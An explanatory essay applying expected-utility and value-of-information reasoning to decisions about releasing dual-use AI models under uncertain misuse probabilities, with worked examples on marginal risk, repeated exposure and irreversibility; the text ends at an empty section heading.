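# Release decisions under uncertain misuse probabilities: when the mean risk is enough and when it is not

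## Release decisions and uncertain misuse probabilities

A release decision is the choice of whether, and in what form, to let other people use an AI model or read a piece of research. The choice is hard when the work is dual-use, meaning that it can be used for harm as well as benefit. For example, a model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who maintain the software and the people who want to break into it. Whoever decides must weigh the benefit of release against the misuse probability, which is the chance that the release leads to a specified serious harm through deliberate misuse over a stated period.

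Usually nobody knows that probability. A developer may think 1 in 10,000 is the most credible figure but be unable to rule out 1 in 100. Under decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, the developer should average the possible figures. This is right only under certain conditions, which many real releases may not meet.

### The options

Developers have more options than releasing a model or withholding it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis with over 100 expert contributors, sets out seven levels of access to a model. They range from no outside access to letting anyone download the model's code, training data and weights (the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output). For a decision about misuse, four options cover most of the range.

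The developer can withhold the model, and an author can leave a result unpublished, but neither eliminates the risk. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that a well-funded adversary may steal the weights, train an imitation on the outputs of a hosted model, or turn to a comparable foreign release.

Another option is to give selected users access before the public release. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" before its public launch in July 2026, according to the AI safety newsletter *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Software security researchers do something similar when they tell a vendor about a flaw and delay publication until the vendor has had time to fix it. Commey's strict condition for such a head start is that the selected defenders have their protection running before the public release date and before adversaries find a substitute.

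A developer can also offer a hosted service, in which users send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists what the developer can still do after such a release: update the safety filters, revoke a user's access, monitor patterns of use, or shut the system down. However, honest users may have to show their data to the provider, and price or eligibility rules may exclude some of them.

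Finally, the developer can publish the weights, or the author can publish the paper. With the weights, people can run the model on their own machines, keep sensitive data there, adapt the model to a neglected language and examine how it works. Open weights are both attractive and risky because people can use them without anyone's permission.

A developer can move along this range only toward openness. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an asymmetry, since a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. GLM-5.3, for instance, went first to vetted security partners, then to a wider public, and finally became available as downloadable weights.

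### Why nobody can recall published weights

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, they can copy them perfectly, and the developer cannot track or delete the copies. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues considered this a real barrier to many casual malicious users. It does not stop a motivated person who has kept a copy or finds one posted elsewhere. Flaws are also harder to fix in open weights, because the publisher can only offer a new version and hope that people adopt it, whereas the host of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once.

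The safeguards also do not last well. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who holds the weights can continue the training, and Tse and colleagues reported that a small number of harmful examples can undo the refusals. One capable team can do this and post the altered model for attackers who lack the skill. A developer deciding whether to release weights therefore has to judge the model that others could make from them, which may be much more dangerous than the one it releases.

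### Marginal risk

Some of the harm that could follow a release would have happened anyway. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models, search engines, textbooks or other tools. If a new open model offers only what people can already get cheaply and easily, its marginal risk is small, even if its abilities look alarming in isolation.

Commey's model gives the idea a simple form. Suppose that a group would find an adequate substitute for the model at a constant rate of λ per year if the developer withheld it. The capability that release adds for that group, t years later, is then

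q × e^(−λt),

where q is the model's usefulness to the group and the exponential term is the chance that the group would still lack a substitute. Commey assumes a rate of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, who would on this assumption need a little over a year on average. After one year the release is worth about 39% of q to them. Opportunists who would hardly ever find a substitute gain nearly the whole of q. The same release can thus have a low marginal risk with respect to a state agency and a high one with respect to a lone amateur.

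Measuring this requires an agreed account of what would have happened otherwise, and Zhang noted that such baselines are often hard to establish. The baseline also shifts, because each published model adds to what people can already do and so makes the next one look less consequential. Bengio and colleagues warned that small increases in risk can add up to a large one even when each release seems acceptable by itself. For example, twenty releases that each independently add a 1 in 2,000 chance of disaster together add a chance of about 1 in 100.

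### Expected utility and the break-even probability

To compare a likely benefit with an unlikely disaster one needs a common scale. Utility is a number that measures how good or preferable an outcome is. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(act) = Σ P(outcome given the act) × U(outcome).

Expected-utility theory recommends the act with the highest probability-weighted sum of utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry has a utility of 5 with the umbrella and 10 without it, and getting wet has a utility of 0. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it gives an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 =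 4, so the walker should take it.

The sizes of the gaps between utilities matter as well as their order. If the three figures are 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes rank as before, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive number, does not change which option is better.

That freedom makes the release problem easy to write down. Set the utility of withholding at zero. Let B be the benefit of release, D the harm if serious misuse follows, and p the misuse probability. Release yields B if no misuse occurs and B − D if it does, so

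EU(release) = (1 − p) × B + p × (B − D) = B − pD.

This is above zero, and release is the better act, when

p < B/D.

The ratio of benefit to harm, B/D, is the break-even probability, the misuse probability at which the expected harm of a release equals its benefit. If the harm would be 1,000 times the benefit, the break-even probability is 1 in 1,000. This formula assumes that misuse would leave the benefit intact. If misuse would also eliminate the benefit, the break-even probability becomes B/(B + D), or 1 in 1,001 in this example.

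The probability p is the marginal risk, or how much publishing the model increases the probability of harm. Suppose the probability of harm over the period is 0.0025 if the developer withholds the model and 0.0030 if the developer publishes it. Then p is the difference, 0.0005. If the break-even probability B/D is 0.001, the developer should publish, because p is below it.

The form of release affects both the benefit B and the damage D. If the developer could shut down a hosted service in time to prevent three quarters of the damage, D would be a quarter as large and, with the same benefit, the break-even probability would be four times as high. Often the benefit will be smaller, though, because fewer people can use or adapt the model.

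### What an uncertain probability is

A second-order distribution is a probability distribution over the possible values of an unknown probability. For example, suppose an urn holds 100 balls, each either red or black. If you knew that 30 were red, your probability of drawing a red ball would be 0.3. If you don't know how many are red, there are 101 possible values for that probability, one for each possible number of red balls, and a second-order distribution describes how confident you are in each.

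If you find all 101 compositions equally credible, the average proportion of red is one half, the same as in an urn you know is evenly filled. But you know less about this urn's composition, so if you draw a red ball and put it back, your probability that the next one is red rises to 0.67, whereas it would stay at 0.5 with the evenly filled urn.

Some writers have doubted that a probability of a probability adds anything. In a 1987 workshop paper, later posted online, Kyburg (*Higher Order Probabilities*, 2013) argued that one can always combine the two levels into a single joint distribution, which in the urn example covers compositions and draws together. Pearl, in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (2013), went further and argued that the model that supplies a probability already contains the information about how accurate it is. The spread remains under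 both arguments, because the "unknown probability" of red is the probability of red given the urn's composition, and you are unsure of the composition.

A more practical worry is where the weights come from. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) asks why anyone who is unsure of a probability should be sure of the distribution over it, and observes that a small error in the distribution can change a decision just as an error in the probability can. Equal weights have some appeal for an urn, but for misuse the "composition" is a set of unknown facts, such as whether a group with the intent exists, whether the model would help it beyond what a textbook offers, and how long the safeguards would hold. The last is a particular problem for open-weight models, and Tse and colleagues concluded that risk estimates are more uncertain for these models than for those behind a controlled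 interface.

### Mean, median, spread and tail

Suppose a developer settles on three possible misuse probabilities and gives each a credence, that is, a degree of confidence.

| Possible misuse probability | Credence | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 60% | 0.00006 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 30% | 0.00015 |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 0.00100 |

The mean probability is the average of the possible values, each weighted by how credible it is. Here it is 0.00121, or about 1 in 830. The median, which splits the credence in half, is 1 in 10,000. The break-even probability is 1 in 1,000. The developer is 90% confident that the true probability is lower than that, and the median is only a tenth of it, but the mean is above it. A release decision based on the median can therefore differ from one based on the mean.

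A mean-preserving spread widens a distribution without changing its mean. If half of the 30% credence on 1 in 2,000 moves down to zero and the other half moves up to 1 in 1,000, the developer is less certain, but the mean is still 0.00121. This lets the developer ask whether uncertainty matters in itself, separately from the average risk. Mean-preserving spreads do not rank every pair of distributions, because two distributions can have the same mean without either being a spread of the other.

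In the table, a tenth of the credence accounts for more than four fifths of the mean. If the developer moved five percentage points of credence from the highest value to the lowest, the mean would drop to about 0.0007 and the decision would change from withholding to release. A tail is fat when extreme values are likely enough to dominate or destabilise the mean in this way.

The St Petersburg gamble is the classic extreme case of a mean far above the typical payoff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses it in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), its entry on rivals to expected utility. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and pays you 2ⁿ dollars if that happens on toss n. Half of all plays pay only $2. But the probability of winning 2ⁿ dollars is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible value of n adds one dollar to the mean, which is therefore infinite.

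### Uncertainty about the size of the harm

A misuse probability cannot exceed 1, so its mean is always finite, but the size of a harm has no obvious upper limit. Being unsure whether an attack would succeed is therefore a different problem from being unsure whether it would kill a hundred people or a million, even if developers describe both risks as "very uncertain".

The uncertainties about p and D can also be linked. Expected harm is the mean of p × D, which equals the product of the two means only if p and D are uncorrelated. Suppose a model is equally likely to be weak, with a misuse probability of 0.0001 and a harm of 100, or strong, with a misuse probability of 0.0019 and a harm of 1,900. The mean probability is 0.001 and the mean harm is 1,000, so their product is 1. The true expected harm is 1.81, because misuse is both more likely and more harmful if the model is strong. Such a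 link is quite plausible for AI models, since greater ability may raise both p and D.

With the harm fixed at a known D, only p is uncertain. Mean-risk reduction replaces the distribution over p with its mean before the developer decides. This would spare the developer a lot of argument about the distribution's shape, but it would also treat a well-measured risk of 1 in 830 the same as the rough guess in the table. When is the mean enough to make the decision?

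## Why an expected-utility choice depends only on the mean probability

The mean misuse probability is enough to decide whether to release a model when the release creates a single chance of misuse, the size of the harm is known and the developer must decide now. Suppose that releasing the model brings a benefit B of 1 and that serious misuse would cause a harm D of 1,000, so the break-even probability is 0.1%. The developer has 90% credence that the misuse probability p is 0.01% and 10% credence that it is 0.8%.

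If p is 0.01%, release is worth 1 − 0.1 = +0.9. If p is 0.8%, release is worth 1 − 8 = −7. Weighting these values by their credences gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × (−7) = +0.11. Withholding is worth 0, so the developer should release the model, although the margin is small.

The mean probability is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 0.8% = 0.089%. A developer who knew that p was exactly 0.089% would value release at 1 − 0.00089 × 1,000, which is also +0.11.

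### The proof

This agreement holds for any distribution. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the possible misuse probabilities, and let w₁, w₂ and so on be the developer's credences in them. The value of release is then

V = Σ wᵢ × (B − pᵢD)

= B × Σ wᵢ − D × Σ wᵢpᵢ

= B − D × Σ wᵢpᵢ

= B − E[p] × D.

The first line weights the value of release at each possible probability by the credence in that probability. The second line multiplies out the brackets and takes B and D outside the sums, which is allowed only if B and D do not depend on p. The credences add up to 1, so the sum multiplying B is 1. The sum multiplying D is the mean probability, E[p]. The result therefore depends on the distribution of p only through its mean, and not separately on its variance, median or highest possible value. For a continuous range of probabilities, integrals replace the sums and the steps are the same.

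Probability theory gives the same result more directly. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) treats a higher-order probability as a conditional expectation, the average of an uncertain quantity given some further fact. Let M be 1 if misuse happens and 0 if it does not. Then p is the average of M given the facts that determine the misuse probability, and averaging p over those facts gives the overall average of M, which is the probability of misuse.

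Even for a risk-averse person, an expected-utility choice depends only on the mean probability. Baron (2017), in *Uncertainty and Probability within Utilitarian Theory*, compares a sure $9.50 with an even chance of $16 or $4, for someone whose utility is the square root of the amount. The gamble pays $10 on average, but its expected utility is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, slightly less than that of the sure sum, so this person should take the sure sum. If the chance of $16 is instead either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal credence, the gamble's expected utility is either 2.6 or 3.4. The average is still 3, so the sure sum is still the better choice. Someone who dreads a disaster should give it a larger D, but this does not make the spread of p matter.

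The median should not replace the mean, because it can favour release when the mean does not. Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, made this point about nuclear power plant failures, for which some people had suggested using the median. Howard treats the unknown probability as a "definitive number", which you would adopt as your probability if you learned it. Logical consistency then requires you to use the mean of its distribution for any decision you must make without further information.

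### The axioms behind it

The proof assumes that a reasonable person would value an uncertain probability by averaging. Decision theorists derive this from axioms about preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities, and a compound lottery has other lotteries as its prizes. The release in the example is a compound lottery, with a 90% chance of a lottery with a 0.01% probability of disaster and a 10% chance of one with a 0.8% probability.

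Under the axiom of reduction of compound lotteries, a person is indifferent between a compound lottery and the simple lottery obtained by multiplying the probabilities through. Here that simple lottery has a 0.089% chance of disaster. When a release has only two possible outcomes, this axiom alone makes the spread irrelevant, because every distribution with the same mean reduces to the same simple lottery.

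The figure of +0.11 also depends on the independence axiom. If you prefer lottery X to lottery Y, the axiom requires you to prefer a 10% chance of X to a 10% chance of Y when the other 90% leads to the same thing in both cases. This makes the value of a lottery linear in its probabilities, so doubling the chance of a disaster doubles the amount that risk subtracts from the value of release.

A person who accepts reduction but not independence might treat a 0.089% chance of disaster as though it were 1%, and so withhold the model. That person would still make the same choice whether 0.089% was a known probability or the mean of a wide distribution. The spread of the distribution can affect a single two-outcome choice only if the person rejects reduction, as in some models of ambiguity aversion.

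These axioms take the probabilities as given, which is awkward here because nobody can observe the probability of misuse directly. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived probabilities from preferences instead. As *The Measurement of Belief* explains, the choices of anyone who satisfies Savage's axioms imply both a subjective probability distribution over states of the world and a utility function over consequences. The value of a decision is its expected utility.

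The best-known part of Savage's system is the sure-thing principle. His example is a businessman considering buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy it if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would, so he should buy it without knowing who will win. More generally, if two acts have the same consequences in some state of the world, that state should not affect the choice between them. This allows the developer to value release separately for each possible p and then add up the results.

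The sure-thing principle is not a principle of logic and can fail, as *The Sure Thing* (Zaffalon and Miranda, 2021) points out. *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Pearl, 2016) discusses a counterexample by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who changed the election to one for mayor. In this version, the businessman believes that buying the property would help the Democratic candidate, who would be a disaster for the city. Buying is a good deal after the election, whoever wins, but it could be a terrible one before it.

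In Pearl's corrected version, the event must be equally probable under both acts. Expected utility is then an average with the same weights for each act, so an act that is better in every case is also better on average.

### The conditions

The proof and its axioms give a list of conditions under which a developer can replace an uncertain p with its mean.

| Condition | An example of how it fails |
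|---|---|
| There is one exposure, meaning one occasion for misuse | Attackers can try again every year |
| The size of the harm is unrelated to p | A stronger model is easier to misuse and also does more damage |
| The developer cannot learn more before acting | A trial with selected users would reveal whether p is high |
| The mean is finite | Larger and larger possible harms add to the expected loss without limit |
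| The people deciding agree on the distribution | One expert has 1% credence in the high value and another has 30% |
| The aim is to maximise expected utility | A board prefers known odds to unknown ones with the same mean |
| The choice does not shift p | Publicity about the release attracts new attackers |

The last failure is the easiest to repair, because the mean probability still determines the choice as long as it is the mean that would hold after the release. Suppose the high value of 0.8% applies only if a capable group is looking for a model like this one. The developer has 10% credence that such a group exists today, but publicity around a release would raise this to 20%. The mean probability given release is then 0.8 × 0.01% + 0.2 × 0.8% = 0.168%, and release is worth −0.68 instead of +0.11.

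Only a causal effect of this kind matters. Suppose developers mostly release their weaker models, so past releases have a low rate of misuse. Release would then be statistically associated with safety, but releasing a strong model would not make it safer. Pearl notes that Jeffrey's remedy, requiring states to be independent of acts, would rule out harmless associations like this one as well as causal effects.

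### The dispute over second-order probabilities

In the 1980s, AI researchers disagreed about whether a program that reasons under uncertainty needs more than one number for each uncertain statement. Cheeseman (1985) argued in *In Defense of Probability* that ordinary probability was enough, and rejected the many new schemes for representing uncertainty. Cheeseman claimed that a decision-maker would reach "exactly the same decision" with a single value as with a whole distribution, and compared this to replacing a complicated body in mechanics with a point mass at its centre of gravity.

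Cheeseman still saw a use for the distribution. If a black box puts out a string of digits, you would give a probability of 0.1 to the first digit being a 7. After seeing 10,000 digits, with each of the ten appearing 1,000 times in no noticeable order, you would give the same probability for the next one. But the standard deviation of your distribution would have dropped to about 0.003, so you would no longer expect further digits to change your mind much. Cheeseman concluded that one number is enough if you cannot get more evidence, and that otherwise you also need a measure of how informative the evidence would be.

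Kyburg reached a similar conclusion in *Higher Order Probabilities* and argued that the probability must equal the mean because anyone who used a different number could be led to accept bets that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose the developer in the running example prices bets using the most credible value of p, 0.01%. A ticket that pays $100,000 if misuse happens would then cost $10. The same ticket can be split into two parts. One pays only if misuse happens and the low value of p was right, and it is worth $9 by the developer's own credences. The other pays only if misuse happens and the high value was right, and it is worth $80. A bettor could buy the whole ticket from the developer for $10, sell back the two parts for $89, and keep $79 whether or not misuse happened.

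Kyburg's argument about second-order probabilities applies only to someone who has credences over the possible values of p. In *Representing Knowledge and Evidence for Decision*, he called single-valued probabilities a poor representation of uncertainty and argued for intervals, so he was not defending precise probabilities. If the developer can say only that p lies between 0.01% and 0.8%, release is worth between +0.9 and −7, and the developer has no mean with which to choose.

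Pearl's *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities* gives another reason to distrust the spread as a guide to a single choice. Pearl reports a warning by the statistician Bruno de Finetti that one can produce almost any spread by choosing which facts to treat as unknown. For example, suppose a hidden bell will ring only if a fair coin lands heads. The probability of heads is 1 if the bell rings and 0 if it doesn't, but nobody would say that the bell makes them less sure that the coin is fair. Likewise, one could describe the probability of misuse as 0.089%, or as 1 if a certain set of future events occurs and 0 otherwise. The two descriptions have the same mean but very different spreads.

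### Baron's case against a separate category of ambiguity

Many writers distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from ambiguity, where they are not. *De Finetti on Uncertainty* notes that this distinction conflicts with the subjectivist view of probability, which de Finetti, Frank Ramsey and Savage developed. On that view, a probability is a person's degree of belief, so a person has one in both cases.

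Baron argues that ambiguity is a feeling that some information is missing, and that this feeling can change without the odds changing. Most people would rather bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture. But the ball from the 50–50 urn will come from the top layer, whose mixture nobody knows. Once people think about this, the "known" urn may seem ambiguous too. Now suppose that after the draw from the unknown urn, a coin flip decides whether your guess or the opposite colour wins. The chance of winning is then plainly one half, as it already was for someone with no reason to favour either colour.

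This is a strong argument about a single bet, and I see no good reply to it from within expected-utility theory.

 It does not settle whether people should be expected-utility maximisers in the first place, which is where defenders of ambiguity aversion usually disagree.

Baron allows two exceptions, one of which is when the probability judgment itself has consequences. He imagines a regulation that forbids building a bridge if the probability of collapse within 100 years is above 2%, so that the builder is liable if an investigation later puts it at 3%. The same could apply to a model release. Suppose a regulator imposes a penalty of 2 on any developer whose released model turns out to have had a misuse probability above 0.5%. In the running example, there is a 10% chance of this, so the expected penalty is 0.2, which is more than the 0.11 that release was worth. If the developer had known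 that p was 0.089%, it would have expected no penalty.

The other exception is biased judgment. Baron gives the example of a person considering adultery, who wants to believe that the affair will stay secret and should distrust that belief for this reason. A developer who wants to release a model is in a similar position. In the running example, release stops being worthwhile once the credence in the high value rises from 10% to about 11.4%, so even slight wishful thinking could reverse the decision. The remedy is to correct the credences, which changes the mean.

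### Repeated exposure

Myers (1993) replied to Cheeseman and Kyburg in *The Need for Second-order Probability Distributions Under Repeated Trials with Nonlinear Utilities*. Myers agreed that the mean probability is enough for a single trial, but argued that it can fail when someone has to repeat an action with the same unknown probability.

Myers' example is a language program that must choose a set of rules and then apply it 100 times, gaining a point for each success and losing one for each failure. One set has a success probability of 0.5. Another has a success probability of either 0.25 or 0.75, with equal credence. The expected score is 0 for both. Myers simulated 10,000 runs of each. The scores cluster around 0 with the known probability, but form two groups, around −50 and +50, with the unknown one. If utility is proportional to the score, the two sets have the same expected utility.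 But if the program's owner will scrap it for scoring below −20, its chance of avoiding this is 98% with the known probability and only about 50% with the unknown one.

The same thing happens with misuse. Suppose people will use a model 100 times, and each use could lead to a serious incident. In one case, the developer knows that the probability of an incident is 1% per use. In the other, the developer thinks the probability is equally likely to be 0 or 2%, and knows it is the same for every use.

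| Over 100 uses | p known to be 1% | p either 0 or 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of incidents | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one incident | 63% | 43% |
| Chance of three or more incidents | 8% | 16% |
| Expected square of the number of incidents | 1.99 | 2.98 |

With the known probability, the chance of at least one incident is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With the unknown probability, there is a 50% chance that the model is completely safe and a 50% chance that p is 2%, in which case the chance of at least one incident is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. The overall chance is the average of 0 and 87%, or about 43%. The expected number of incidents is still the same as with the known probability, because an unsafe model often leads to several.

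Which column is worse depends on how the loss grows with the number of incidents. If the first incident does all the damage, as with human extinction or the collapse of a company, the developer should prefer the unknown probability. If society can absorb one or two incidents but not a third, the unknown probability is twice as dangerous as the known one.

Jensen's inequality explains both results. For a concave function f, one whose graph bends downwards, the average of the function is at most the function of the average:

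E[f(p)] ≤ f(E[p]).

For a convex function, whose graph bends upwards, the inequality reverses. The chance of at least one incident in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is concave in p. Raising p from 0 to 1% adds 63 percentage points to this chance over 100 uses, but raising it from 1% to 2% adds only 23, because many of the extra incidents happen after a first one. A mean-preserving spread in p therefore lowers the expected loss when the loss can happen only once.

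Now suppose the loss is proportional to the square of the number of incidents, perhaps because each new attack strains hospitals that are still treating victims of the last one. The expected square is np + n(n − 1)p², which is convex in p, so the spread in p raises the expected loss. The same is true of any loss in which each further incident adds more harm than the one before.

The effect can change a release decision. Suppose the two possible values of p, 0.01% and 0.8%, now apply to each of 100 uses. The model brings a total benefit of 75, and the first incident causes a loss of 1,000, with no further loss from later incidents. Release therefore breaks even when the chance of at least one incident is 7.5%. If the developer knew that p was 0.089% per use, that chance would be 8.5%, and the developer should withhold the model. With the actual distribution, the chance is 6.4%, and the developer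 should release it.

### One unknown probability or many

All this assumes that the uses share one unknown probability. Myers illustrates the alternative with a cave full of urns. If someone picks a new urn at random before every draw, the results are the same as for a single urn with the average mixture. The distribution of mixtures matters only when all the draws come from one unknown urn. Myers rejects changing urns as unrealistic, since they would mean that the probabilities in the world kept changing.

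That reasoning seems too hasty for releases. All users of a model share the same weights, which either contain a dangerous ability or don't, so a hundred uses of one model are like a hundred draws from a single urn. A hundred unrelated models, with different abilities and different users, may be closer to a hundred separate urns. Most real cases will lie in between, so the developer has to estimate how much of the uncertainty concerns facts that all the exposures share.

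Shared facts also make one incident evidence about the likelihood of others. Howard showed that the failure of one nuclear plant in a group can significantly raise the probability we should assign to another failing. In the running example, a single incident would raise the credence in the high value from 10% to about 90%, and the mean probability for the next use from 0.089% to 0.72%. If the developer can still withdraw the model then, waiting for such evidence has value. If not, the developer must account for the possible run of incidents from the start.

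Howard's analysis also shows that the probability of a given number of incidents in n uses depends only on the first n moments of the distribution, which are the averages of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ. The mean is therefore enough for one use, and the mean and variance are enough for two. For example, the chance that two uses both lead to an incident is E[p²], which is 0.01% if p is known to be 1% and 0.02% if p is equally likely to be 0 or 2%.

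### When the probability and the harm move together

A developer can also make the wrong choice with a single exposure by averaging p and D separately, as the example of the weak and strong models showed. Suppose that misuse is ten times as likely in both cases, at 0.1% with a harm of 100 and 1.9% with a harm of 1,900. The product of the means is then 10, while the expected harm is 18.1. If release brought a benefit of 15, using the product of the means would give it a net value of 5, but its expected net value is −3.1.

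The difference is the covariance of p and D, a measure of how far they rise and fall together:

E[pD] = E[p] × E[D] + Cov(p, D).

Here the covariance is 8.1, but it can also be negative. Suppose small-scale fraud is easy and mass murder is hard, so the two equally credible cases are a 1.9% chance of a harm of 100 and a 0.1% chance of a harm of 1,900. The means are the same as before, but the expected harm is now 1.9, and the product of the means overstates it about fivefold.

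An uncertain benefit complicates the choice less. If misuse leaves the benefit intact, B and p are not multiplied, and the developer can use the mean of each even if stronger models are both more useful and more dangerous. If misuse would also destroy the benefit, B and p are multiplied, and the developer again has to work through the cases one at a time.

### Averaging outcomes

Expected utility still applies when exposure is repeated or when p and D are linked. In both cases, the developer should work out the consequences for each possible value of an input, such as the probability per use, and then average those consequences, rather than average the input first.

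This amounts to listing the outcomes in enough detail. "Misuse" is too coarse a description if it could mean a harm of 100 or of 1,900. In the example with the positive link, misuse with a harm of 100 has a mean probability of 0.05%, and misuse with a harm of 1,900 has one of 0.95%. Multiplying each harm by its own mean probability gives 0.05 + 18.05 = 18.1, the correct answer. The general form of the result is

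EU(release) = Σ E[P(outcome)] × U(outcome),

where the sum runs over every outcome that differs in utility. For 100 uses of a model, the outcomes are the 101 possible numbers of incidents.

Myers was therefore right that a developer cannot evaluate a series of exposures using only the mean probability for a single exposure. But this does not refute Kyburg, who combined the unknown probability and the outcomes in a single joint distribution. Kyburg acknowledged that looking only at the separate distributions may lose information. His method also gives the right answer to Myers' problem if the outcomes in the joint distribution are whole runs of 100 uses.

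In practice, whether the mean is enough depends largely on the period the misuse probability covers. If p is the chance of at least one serious incident over the model's whole lifetime, and only the first incident matters, the developer needs only the mean of p. Suppose the probability per use is equally likely to be 0 or 2%, and the model is used 100 times. The lifetime probability is then either 0 or 87%, with a mean of 43%. A developer who averages the per-use probabilities before compounding them would overestimate it at 63%.

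## Learning before an irreversible release

A developer who can learn more before releasing a model needs to know more than the mean misuse probability. In the running example, there is a 90% chance that the misuse probability is 0.01%, which makes releasing now worth +0.9, and a 10% chance that it is 0.8%, which makes releasing now worth −7. The average is 0.11. If a perfect test could first reveal which probability is correct, the developer would release the model if the risk was low and withhold it, for a value of 0, if the risk was high. The expected value would rise to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.81.

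A developer who knew that the probability was exactly 0.089% would learn nothing from the same test, so only the uncertain developer has a reason to wait for it.

### The value of information

The value of information is the expected value of choosing after the information arrives, minus the value of the best choice without it. For a choice between release and withholding, it is

VOI = E[max(0, B − pₛD)] − max(0, B − E[p] × D),

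where pₛ is the mean probability after the developer has seen test result s. The perfect test is worth 0.81 − 0.11 = 0.70.

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose one flags 80% of high-risk models but also 10% of low-risk ones.

| Result | Chance of this result | Credence in the high value afterwards | Value of release | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flag | 83% | 2.4% | +0.71 | Release |
| Flag | 17% | 47% | −2.82 | Withhold |

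The developer now has an 83% chance of getting 0.71 and otherwise gets 0, for an expected value of 0.589. The test is therefore worth 0.479, about two thirds as much as a perfect test.

Information has value because the value of the best choice is convex in the developer's beliefs. If c is the credence in the high value, release is worth 0.9 − 7.9c, and the best choice is worth

max(0, 0.9 − 7.9c).

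Plotted against c, this is a line that falls to zero at c = 11.4% and then stays flat, so it is convex. A test result moves c up or down, but the average of the possible new credences is still 10%. By Jensen's inequality, the average value after the test is at least the value before it. A free test can never lower the expected utility of a developer who maximises it, since the developer could always ignore the result.

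This is why the spread of the second-order distribution matters. Each row below has 90% credence in the lower value and 10% in the higher one, and each row after the first is a mean-preserving spread of the row above.

| Possible misuse probabilities | Value of releasing now | Value after a perfect test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.089% only | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0.088% or 0.098% | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |
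| 0.08% or 0.17% | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 0.01% or 0.8% | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

In the second row, the developer is uncertain, but both possible values are below the break-even probability of 0.1%, so no result would change the decision. Resolving uncertainty is worthwhile only if the possible values fall on both sides of the break-even point.

An informative test can also be worthless because the developer is already too confident for the result to change the decision. With 1% credence in the high value instead of 10%, release is worth 0.82. A flag from the imperfect test would raise the credence to about 7.5%, still below the 11.4% threshold, so the developer would release the model anyway. Before paying for a test, a developer should therefore ask which result would stop the release. If none would, the test may reassure people but has no value for this decision.

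### The cost of waiting

Waiting is worthwhile when the information is worth more than the combined loss from the test and the delay. If that loss is fixed, the developer in the running example should accept up to 0.70 for the perfect test and up to 0.479 for the imperfect one.

The main drawback of delay is often that the model becomes less useful as competitors catch up. Suppose each month of delay reduces the benefit by 0.05, while the possible harm stays the same. The developer loses this benefit only if it eventually releases the model, so with the imperfect test the expected loss is 0.83 × 0.05 = 0.0415 a month. Waiting is worthwhile for up to about eleven and a half months for the imperfect test and about fifteen and a half for the perfect one. With only 1% credence in the high value, even a perfect test is worth only 0.07 and justifies a delay of about six weeks.

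These limits apply only if the delay produces information. In its account of cost-benefit analysis, the OECD assigns extra value to delay only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. A six-month pause in which nobody runs a useful test postpones the release without informing the decision.

### The irreversibility effect

Economists first worked out this problem for land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knows how much people will value it later. Preserving it keeps the option of developing it later, while developing it is irreversible. They concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict such development to some extent. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year, which he called the irreversibility effect.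 The prospect of learning more favours the choice that the decision-maker can still change. Neither result requires the decision-maker to be risk-averse.

The running example shows the effect if we divide it into two equal periods. In each period, having the model in use is worth +0.45 if the risk is low and −3.5 if it is high. Suppose the developer learns for certain between the periods whether the risk is low or high, whatever it did in the first period.

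Publishing the weights now commits the developer for both periods and has an expected value of 0.11. If the developer withholds them for the first period, it gives up an expected 0.055, but it can then see the news and publish in the second period only if the news is good. That option is worth 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405. The developer should wait, even though publishing now has a positive expected value.

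Option value is what the developer gains by keeping the choice open. Without news, waiting and then publishing would be worth only 0.055, so the option value is 0.405 − 0.055 = 0.35. Environmental economists call this quasi-option value. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, distinguishes it from the option value used in the study of investments, which compares being able to postpone a project with having to take it now or never. Here the investment version is 0.405 − 0.11 = 0.295, which is lower because it already subtracts the 0.055 the developer loses by waiting. Anyone who reports an "option value" for delaying a release should say which one they mean, or a reader may subtract that loss twice.

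### When learning does not favour caution

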